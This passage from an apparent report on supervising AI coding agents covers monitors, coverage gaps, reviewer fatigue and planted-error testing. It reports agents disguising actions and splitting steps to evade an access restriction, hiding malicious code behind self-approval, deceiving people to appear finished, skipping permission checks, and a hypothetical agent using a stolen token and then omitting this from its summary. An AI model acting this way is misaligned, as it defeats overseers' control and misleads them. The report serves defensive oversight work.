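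If Amazon is right about the wiki, a review that looked only for AI-written code would have missed the problem. Companies also need to check the advice that agents give. The software company could require its agent to link to the page it relied on and give the date of the page's last update. The company could also require the programmer to open the page before making a risky change.

The reported rule would also have been a crude way to sort changes by risk. A junior engineer's spelling correction would have needed senior sign-off, but a senior engineer's billing change would not. If junior and mid-level programmers supervise 600 of the coding agent's 1,000 weekly changes, senior sign-off at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours a week, or five senior engineers working full time. Wharton recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect things such as revenue or legal compliance,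 which is a better rule because it depends on the possible harm.

### Releasing changes without human review

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026 about letting AI agents change live systems without human review, but the evidence is weak. Among organisations with agents, the share that allowed such changes or were working towards allowing them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure includes 32% that already allowed them, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were working towards it. Plumb reports that the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

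The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence. Both samples were self-selected, and the surveys did not track the same organisations over time. Greater seniority among the August respondents doesn't explain the whole fall, because the figure also dropped from 88% to 61% among people with the final say on buying AI. But VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), based on an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, had put the figure at about two-thirds, so it varies a good deal between samples.

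Relying on tests alone is risky. Among respondents to the August survey whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed testing and then failed customers in the previous year.

The software company could still let some changes go live after automated tests alone, provided it can reverse them within minutes and they don't touch money, logins or customers' data. It should keep reviewing a random sample of these changes, and it can use the sample to check whether its staff understand the work as well as whether the code is sound.

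*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a strict version of this for AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, they would have to pause its development, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. The proposal is new and its benefits are unproven, but a small version would take the software company very little effort. Once a week, someone outside the team could pick one unreviewed change and ask the programmer who requested it to explain what it does. If the programmer can't, changes of that kind should go back to human review.

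## Monitoring what the system does

A reviewer who reads a finished change sees only what the agent delivered. While making a good change, the agent might have opened customers' records or used a programmer's password, and nothing in the code would show it. The software company therefore needs a monitor as well as reviewers.

### What a monitor reads

Most monitors read the commands the agent runs, the files it edits and the output it gets back. These are good evidence of what happened but often leave the reason unclear. For example, deleting a folder is alarming unless the user asked for a clean-up, so the monitor also needs to see the user's request.

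A monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought, the working notes that current models write in ordinary language before they act. If the notes contain a plan to get around a restriction, the monitor can flag it even when each command looks normal. But as the replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed, a model's notes about its situation can be a poor guide to what it will do.

Network traffic shows which outside addresses the agent's machine contacts and how much data it sends. It reveals little about why, but a separate machine can collect it, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own logs. It is most useful where the agent should have no outside connection. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises, for example, any traffic to the public internet would have justified an alert, whatever Claude believed about where it was.

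### When a monitor acts

A monitor can check each action before the agent carries it out, follow a session as it runs, or read the record afterwards. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "blocking interventions" from "asynchronous monitoring" of actions the agent has already taken.

Only a check before each action can prevent the first harmful one. But such checks make the agent wait, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so a company has good reason to block only fairly clear cases. A slower, more capable model can review the whole session afterwards, but by then the damage may be done. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds. A monitor that follows the session live can miss the first harmful step but still prevent later ones.

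How quickly a monitor has to work depends on the limits already in place. If deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they now do at Railway, a monitor that reports within 30 minutes leaves nearly two days to cancel one. A report that arrives 30 minutes after customer records leak is too late, so the company has to block that kind of harm in advance.

### Why single actions can look harmless

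In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and split its work into smaller steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can assess the refusal and the repeated attempts together, whereas one that judged each step separately could easily have passed them all.

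The attack on a GitHub project during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July also consisted largely of ordinary-looking steps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, says the agent registered accounts, submitted a real bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, and used a second account to make the change look approved. Programmers open accounts, fix bugs and approve each other's fixes every day. The strongest sign of an attack was that one agent controlled both accounts, which no one could see from the approval alone.

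Sometimes reviewing even one whole trajectory is not enough to detect an attack. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that same customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers would prefer it to keep none. Anthropic has had the same difficulty in its research on how people use agents, because it can analyse only isolated actions in its API data. In Claude Code, it can link requests across sessions and follow work from start to finish.

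The software company should keep its own logs for much longer than 30 days. Anthropic discovered its January break-in in August, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts.

### From a flag to a human decision

Suppose the coding agent is fixing a fault in the company's invoices. It tries to open a file of billing settings but doesn't have permission. The agent searches the machine, finds a programmer's access token, and uses it to read the file. It then fixes the fault and writes a summary that mentions only the fix.

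The session ends at 10:20. By 10:40 the monitor has read it, categorized it as "worked around a restriction" and rated it moderately severe. A second model looks for common innocent explanations, such as a message from the programmer telling the agent to use the token. It finds none and sends the security engineer on duty a short summary with a link to the log.

The engineer reads the log itself, because the summary could be wrong. The engineer mainly checks whether anyone authorised the agent to use the token, what else the token could open, and whether the agent sent anything outside the company. In this case nobody had authorised its use, but the file held no customer data and nothing left the company. The engineer cancels the token, takes the agent off billing work and tells the head of security, who decides whether to suspend the agent altogether. The engineer also searches earlier sessions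 for the same token and records the episode as a breach, although it did no harm.

A real breach can drop out at any point along this path. Suppose the monitor covers 60% of sessions and flags 90% of the serious breaches it reads. The second model passes on 80% of those, and the engineer recognises 75% of the ones that arrive. The chance that a serious breach leads to any action is then:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.324, or about 32%

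The 90% figure alone would be very misleading. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, criticises AI companies for publishing such figures. It recommends that they report what share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, how many test attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

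### How many alerts are real

Suppose the coding agent completes 100,000 sessions and seriously breaches its limits in 10 of them. The monitor catches 90% of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The company therefore receives about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real (one in 57) and about 500 are false alarms (0.5% of 99,990). Most alerts are false, despite the low error rate, because there are nearly 10,000 other sessions for every serious one.

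Whether 509 alerts are too many depends on how quickly they arrive. If each of the company's 1,000 weekly changes takes one session, 100,000 sessions will take nearly two years and produce about five alerts a week. At 20 minutes each, an engineer can read a week's alerts in under two hours. At an AI company that ran 100,000 sessions a day, reading the alerts would take about 170 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people.

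If the monitor covers only 60% of sessions, it reads about 6 of the 10 serious ones and catches about 5. It also raises only about 300 false alarms, so the engineers have less to do, and a supervisor who judges by the number of alerts might think the agent has improved. The estimate of 5 holds only if the uncovered sessions are no more dangerous than the rest. If 8 of the serious sessions are uncovered, the monitor catches fewer than 2.

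A second filter makes alerts more manageable but can discard real ones. Anthropic uses one in its internal monitoring, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases it also removed most of the true alerts. Such a filter would reduce the software company's 500 false alarms to about 3. If it also discarded 5 of the 9 real alerts, engineers would have only 7 alerts to read, 4 of them real, but the company would miss 6 of the 10 serious sessions.

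Mowshowitz thinks the losses are tolerable if the filter discards real alerts roughly at random, since an agent that misbehaves repeatedly will still be caught eventually. Consistently discarding alerts about one kind of misconduct is much worse. The company should have someone read a sample of what the filter removes.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own models, according to Tarre. Within 30 minutes of a conversation ending, the monitor reads all of it, including the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Staff see only the conversations it flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

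In five months OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but found no evidence that they had motives beyond the task.

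The monitor has been useful. It found incidents that would probably have gone unnoticed, and the "Access is denied" case led OpenAI to rewrite a prompt that had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents then became rarer, though they didn't stop. The monitor also raised few enough alerts for people to investigate. If "tens of millions" means 20 million trajectories, it raised one moderate alert for every 20,000. A false alarm rate of 0.5% would have produced about 100,000 alerts.

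These figures don't show how much the monitor missed. The real alerts among the 1,000 could be nearly all of the agents' moderate misconduct or a tenth of it. By the rule of three, the absence of top-level alerts in 20 million trajectories would put the rate of such behaviour below about 1 in 7 million, but only if the monitor recognised it every time. If it recognised one case in a hundred, the same result would be compatible with up to 300 cases.

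OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the share of cases its monitor misses in real use. It reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* replies that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The monitor also had a perfect score in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says these tests were in several respects easier for the monitor than real use.

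The software company could try to estimate how many serious sessions its monitor misses by reading sessions the monitor did not flag, but this works badly for rare events. In the example above, the monitor missed one serious session among more than 99,000 unflagged ones. If an engineer read 1,000 of those and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 300 missed sessions.

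Planted tests are more practical. The company could run 30 harmless sessions that contain behaviour the monitor ought to flag. If the monitor flags 27, its estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. The estimate is reliable only if the tests resemble what the agent would really do, so the company should base them on breaches in its own log where it can.

### Gaps in Anthropic's coverage

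Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes its internal monitoring in unusual detail. Two monitors read staff's use of its models after the fact. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the model wrote. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt the model was answering. ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz both give the sampling rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Coverage |
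|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other reasoning and output with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls by common coding agents that might have an important effect | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

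The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. After filtering, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, so people never look at the vast majority of what the agents do.

According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic that was monitored at a rate of 0.2%. A monitor that read 0.2% of sessions and caught 90% of the serious ones it read would have less than a 2% chance of catching any of ten serious sessions. Long sessions are more likely to be sampled if Anthropic samples each request separately. In a session with 200 requests, the monitor would have about a one in three chance of reading at least one, though that request might be innocuous.

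A low review rate can be sensible for traffic that is nearly always harmless, but it depends on someone's judgement about which traffic is dangerous. Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. He also objects to Anthropic's decision to leave out steps without tool use, because a model could plan something or try to persuade its user in those steps.

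In another case, Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring an employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and the monitoring did not cover those either. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs running on the cluster.

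Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

A high overall coverage rate would not rule out a case like this. OpenAI's monitor misses less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, and most of the missed traffic comes from custom-built or local setups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that could be nearly 20,000, and custom setups may well belong to people doing unusual work. The software company can look for unmonitored sessions by comparing its monitor's log with its AI supplier's bill. If the supplier charges for 1,040 sessions in a week and the monitor has read 1,000, someone should find the other 40.

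In a different kind of failure, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, while the company thought they were running. The gap affected about 50,000 contractors and, as The Next Web reported, 133 million chats. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging of what they would have flagged, so nobody could tell from the empty log that anything was wrong.

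Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The outcome is reassuring, but the gap lasted far too long. The software company could catch a fault like this within a day by sending its monitor one planted breach every morning and alerting an engineer if the monitor doesn't flag it.

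Before the August report, Anthropic had said that it hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage. On 31 August it announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls may matter more than the wider coverage, because without them an employee with an exempt account can accidentally create a new gap.

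### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, compares monitoring with agents' ability to evade it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June explains that this means the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority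 effort to shut it down.

When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Agents were noticeably worse at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering.

The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

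The final report did not need the companies' approval, which gave the assessment real independence. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on previous arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

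The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. It covers models the companies were using in February and March, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026, and until then a supervisor shouldn't rely on the May conclusion for newer models.

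### Reading the agent's reasoning

METR thought monitoring would probably work in early 2026, largely because the agents reasoned in writing. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and their architecture made long chains of reasoning impossible without it. An agent with a complicated plan would therefore have had to write much of it where a monitor could read it. METR's experience inside Anthropic supports this. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

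Anthropic relies on something similar in its own case for low risk. It argues that its models are unlikely to be good at reasoning or acting covertly, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this were wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the argument is probably correct for now, but he is wary because the evidence comes from tests, and a model good at hiding its abilities might recognise a test and hide them.

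Training can make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. Developers train models partly by grading their work and reinforcing whatever gets a high grade. If the grade depends on the reasoning as well as the result, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed reasoning to grading in several models. This affected at least 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5.

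According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to a monitor, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Anthropic had thought it had removed almost every source of the problem, but then found more. A developer could cause the same problem by deliberately training a model to produce fewer alerts. The model might misbehave less, or it might just stop writing down what it was about to do.

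OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A monitor that worked on one version may therefore work less well on the next, so a supervisor should repeat the planted tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

The choice of model for the monitor also matters. A monitor based on the same model as the agent may miss the same things, while an older one may be unable to interpret what a much more capable agent is doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents tried to do a second task alongside their assigned one, and another model had to flag them. Its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. The software company should therefore test its monitor with the agent it uses rather than rely on the monitor's score with a different agent.

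Customers also get less of the reasoning than developers do. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic summarises its models' thinking by default, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. With Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, another model also paraphrases much of what the agent writes between its actions. If the coding agent runs on Fable 5, the company's monitor reads a shortened account of the reasoning, which may leave out a revealing detail. Any mention of getting around a restriction is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the agent behaved. The monitor should rely mainly on the commands the agent ran and the connections its machine made.

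## Keeping human supervisors attentive and competent

The software company expects its reviewers to catch 70% of the agent's 20 serious defects each week. If they become less careful and catch only 50%, 10 defects get through instead of 6, and the extra four cost the company $4,000 a week.

The company might not notice that its reviewers had become less attentive. They would report 10 defects a week instead of 14, but the number would also fall if the agent had improved. They would still open every change, and the log would still contain an approval for each one.

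### Trust after a run of successes

People watch an automated system less closely once it has worked well for a while. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and an operator watched for faults. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

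Reviewing code is more active than watching dials, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But defects are rare here too. Reviewing all 1,000 weekly changes takes just over eight full-time people, so each reads about 120, of which two or three are seriously defective. A reviewer who approved all 120 without reading them would be right 98% of the time.

Researchers distinguish two ways of relying too much on automation. Automation complacency is a failure to check, so that people miss a problem the system didn't report, as when a reviewer misses a defect because the agent's summary doesn't mention it. Automation bias is a tendency to follow the system's advice when it is wrong, as when a reviewer accepts the agent's false claim that a function is safe. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both when a system first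 fails after working correctly many times.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that both problems occur when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training doesn't eliminate them. Telling the company's reviewers to be more careful will therefore probably achieve little if they also have their own programming deadlines. Paying less attention to a task that nearly always turns out fine is fairly sensible for a busy person. It becomes dangerous when the agent changes, for example because the supplier has replaced the model, and the reviewers keep checking it as lightly as they checked the old version.

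### Habitual approval

People who have to approve many harmless requests may start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although people can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

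Anthropic also reports a direct test of attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

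Auto mode, in which an AI classifier screens the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that people had approved, and people refused only 6 that it had allowed. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. If people's refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. People seem to have mostly caught the commands that were easiest to recognise.

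Anthropic ran this study to support its own product. The result probably exaggerates how careless people are at work, because the testers were in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% is evidence of fatigue only if the testers who saw the dangerous command late were otherwise like those who saw it early. Even so, real users would have to be several times as careful as these testers to reach the 70% that the software company assumes, and that is for short commands, which are easier to judge than whole changes.

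Some users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

### What experienced users do instead

A user who stops approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The figure passes 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working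 to when it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check every action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's own staff intervened less as the agent came to need less help. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

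The study suggests that experienced users aren't simply neglectful, but it doesn't show that their supervision works. The Decoder points out that even they leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many of the interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People who dislike supervising an agent may also give up long before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from beginners in more than experience.

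Anthropic did not measure the share of harmful actions that users interrupted in time, which would be the best evidence. Interrupting also can't prevent a harmful action that takes only a few seconds, such as the deletion at PocketOS. The software company could let its programmers rely on interruption where they can undo whatever the agent does, and keep requiring approval in advance for everything else.

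### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Too many warnings can have the same effect as too many requests for approval. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them.

Anthropic had this kind of trouble with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise and earn rewards. Some environments had faults that let a model earn the reward by cheating, and Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. An automated system reviewed the environments, and a person had to rule on each one it flagged. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that by that spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them.

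In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification.

Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic does not say how many of these mistakes there were or why they happened, so reviewer overload is only a plausible explanation.

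Wrongly dismissed flags can also make a monitor look less accurate than it is. Suppose a monitor raises 20 flags, 10 of them correct, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 4 of the correct ones. The log will then list only 6 of the 20 flags as correct, or 30% instead of 50%. The reviewers then have a reason to trust the next flag less, and whoever maintains the monitor may make it less sensitive.

The software company can reduce this danger by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person re-examine a few dismissals, chosen at random, each week. The second person should reach their own verdict before seeing the first. Whoever built or requested the flagged work shouldn't dismiss the flag, although they may be the best person to explain it.

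### Loss of skill

A supervisor can be attentive and still not know enough to recognise a fault. Bainbridge explains that knowledge fades in people who only watch, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and develop it only by using it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

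Automation also leaves people with the hardest part of the job. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and that requires more skill than routine work does. A programmer who wrote the company's billing system may see at once that a change will charge some customers twice, but someone who joined last year and has only ever approved the agent's changes may not.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is often taken as evidence that AI causes doctors to lose skill. The study examined four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The study measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

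In the three months before the clinics had the software, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the instrument. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, stresses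 that this time could significantly affect how many adenomas they found. The largest falls were at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Detection was also below the original 28.4% on days with AI, at 25.3%, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost skill and then got some help from the software, but a heavier workload could also explain this pattern.

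Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget what they had learned. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. The remedies differ, because more time and fewer distractions can restore attention, while lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

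### How small breaches become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known about problems with the seals since the 1970s. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying, and popularised the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards.

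Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers worked out what had gone wrong each time and fixed it. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Astronomy magazine reports that NASA staff followed every prescribed procedure. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She did not think anyone had been knowingly reckless; the engineering analysis and the successful flights had persuaded people that flying was safe.

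The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose it bypasses 10 restrictions in January without doing any harm, and the number grows by 10% a month. If the supervisors compare each month only with the one before, they will never see a striking change, but by the following January the number will be 31. They should compare each month's number with a limit they wrote down at the start, and count breaches whether or not they did harm. Raising that limit loosens a restriction, so the manager and the head of security must both agree to it.

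Vaughan also found that knowledge was scattered across separate parts of NASA, according to AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from a US health agency. At the software company, one team might know that the agent has started to skip tests and another that it has used a programmer's token, and each might treat its discovery as a quirk. Somebody should review all the breaches together once a month.

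Normalisation of deviance is much easier to recognise after a disaster, because every engineering team must tolerate some anomalies and most turn out to be harmless. Supervisors can judge anomalies more honestly by writing down in advance what would change their minds. For example, if they accept a skipped test because it affected only internal tools, they might also record that they will restrict the agent the first time it skips a test on customer billing.

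### Responsibility without authority

Some supervisors notice a problem but can't do anything about it. David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, has described a double bind in which a person is responsible for a result but lacks the authority to control it. He warned that people in this position may come to always accept or always reject the machine's answer.

Suppose a reviewer at the software company can approve a change or send it back, but has to explain every delay to a manager with a delivery target. The company blames the reviewer if a defect gets through, but most defects surface months later, if at all. Approving a bad change therefore probably causes the reviewer no immediate trouble, while sending back a sound one starts an argument that day. Most people would learn to approve changes, and their signatures would then mainly determine who takes the blame.

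To give reviewers real authority, the company should let them hold a change without first proving it defective, since holding one sound change for a day does the company little harm. It should also exclude review time from the delivery target and let the engineer on duty suspend the agent at any hour without asking permission.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those in its project without approval. A classifier screens riskier actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

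Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and an AI model graded the harm.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant confirmation requests. He also notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The classifier did worse on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them, though the sample was only 52. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

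It is less certain whether people pay more attention to the approvals that remain. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they do when a request is worth thinking about, but nobody has shown that the same person becomes more careful after the trivial requests disappear. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review himself, because the reviews affect other teams.

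The software company could similarly stop requiring approval for anything the agent does in its private copy of the program, and require it only for changes to billing, logins and the live product. It could ask the reviewer a question about each of those changes, such as which customers the change will affect, instead of only offering an approval button. The question should vary, or reviewers will soon answer it as thoughtlessly as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

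### Rotation and work done without the agent

The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect and comes mainly from the vigilance research and the fall in refusals during Anthropic's experiment. Neither shows how long a code reviewer can work well. An hour or two of review followed by other work is a reasonable starting point, and the company can adjust it if reviewers turn out to miss more at the end of a session.

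The drawback of rotation is that the new person has to catch up. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant manually arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If the company's on-duty engineers change every hour, none of them may know what the agent was doing earlier in the day. It would be better to rotate ordinary review often and keep the same engineer on alerts for a whole shift.

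When reviewers rotate out, they could write some changes themselves. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. If each of the company's eight reviewers wrote two changes a week that the agent would otherwise have written, at $50 of lost savings per change, this would cost $800 a week. It would pay for itself if it prevented even one defect a week from getting through. Reviewers should choose changes in the riskiest parts of the program, which they most need to understand.

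Practice should include faults as well as routine work. The company could give reviewers an old version of the program with a known defect and ask them to find the defect without AI. Bainbridge cautions that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she argues that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

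Some staff may welcome doing the work by hand. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The software company can check whether its reviewers still catch 70% of defects by planting some of its own. Somebody outside the review team takes a sound change, adds a realistic defect and puts it in the queue. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In its experiment, Anthropic also planted one error for each person.

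Suppose the company plants 40 errors a quarter, about three a week, and reviewers catch 28 of them. The estimated catch rate is 70%. If *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

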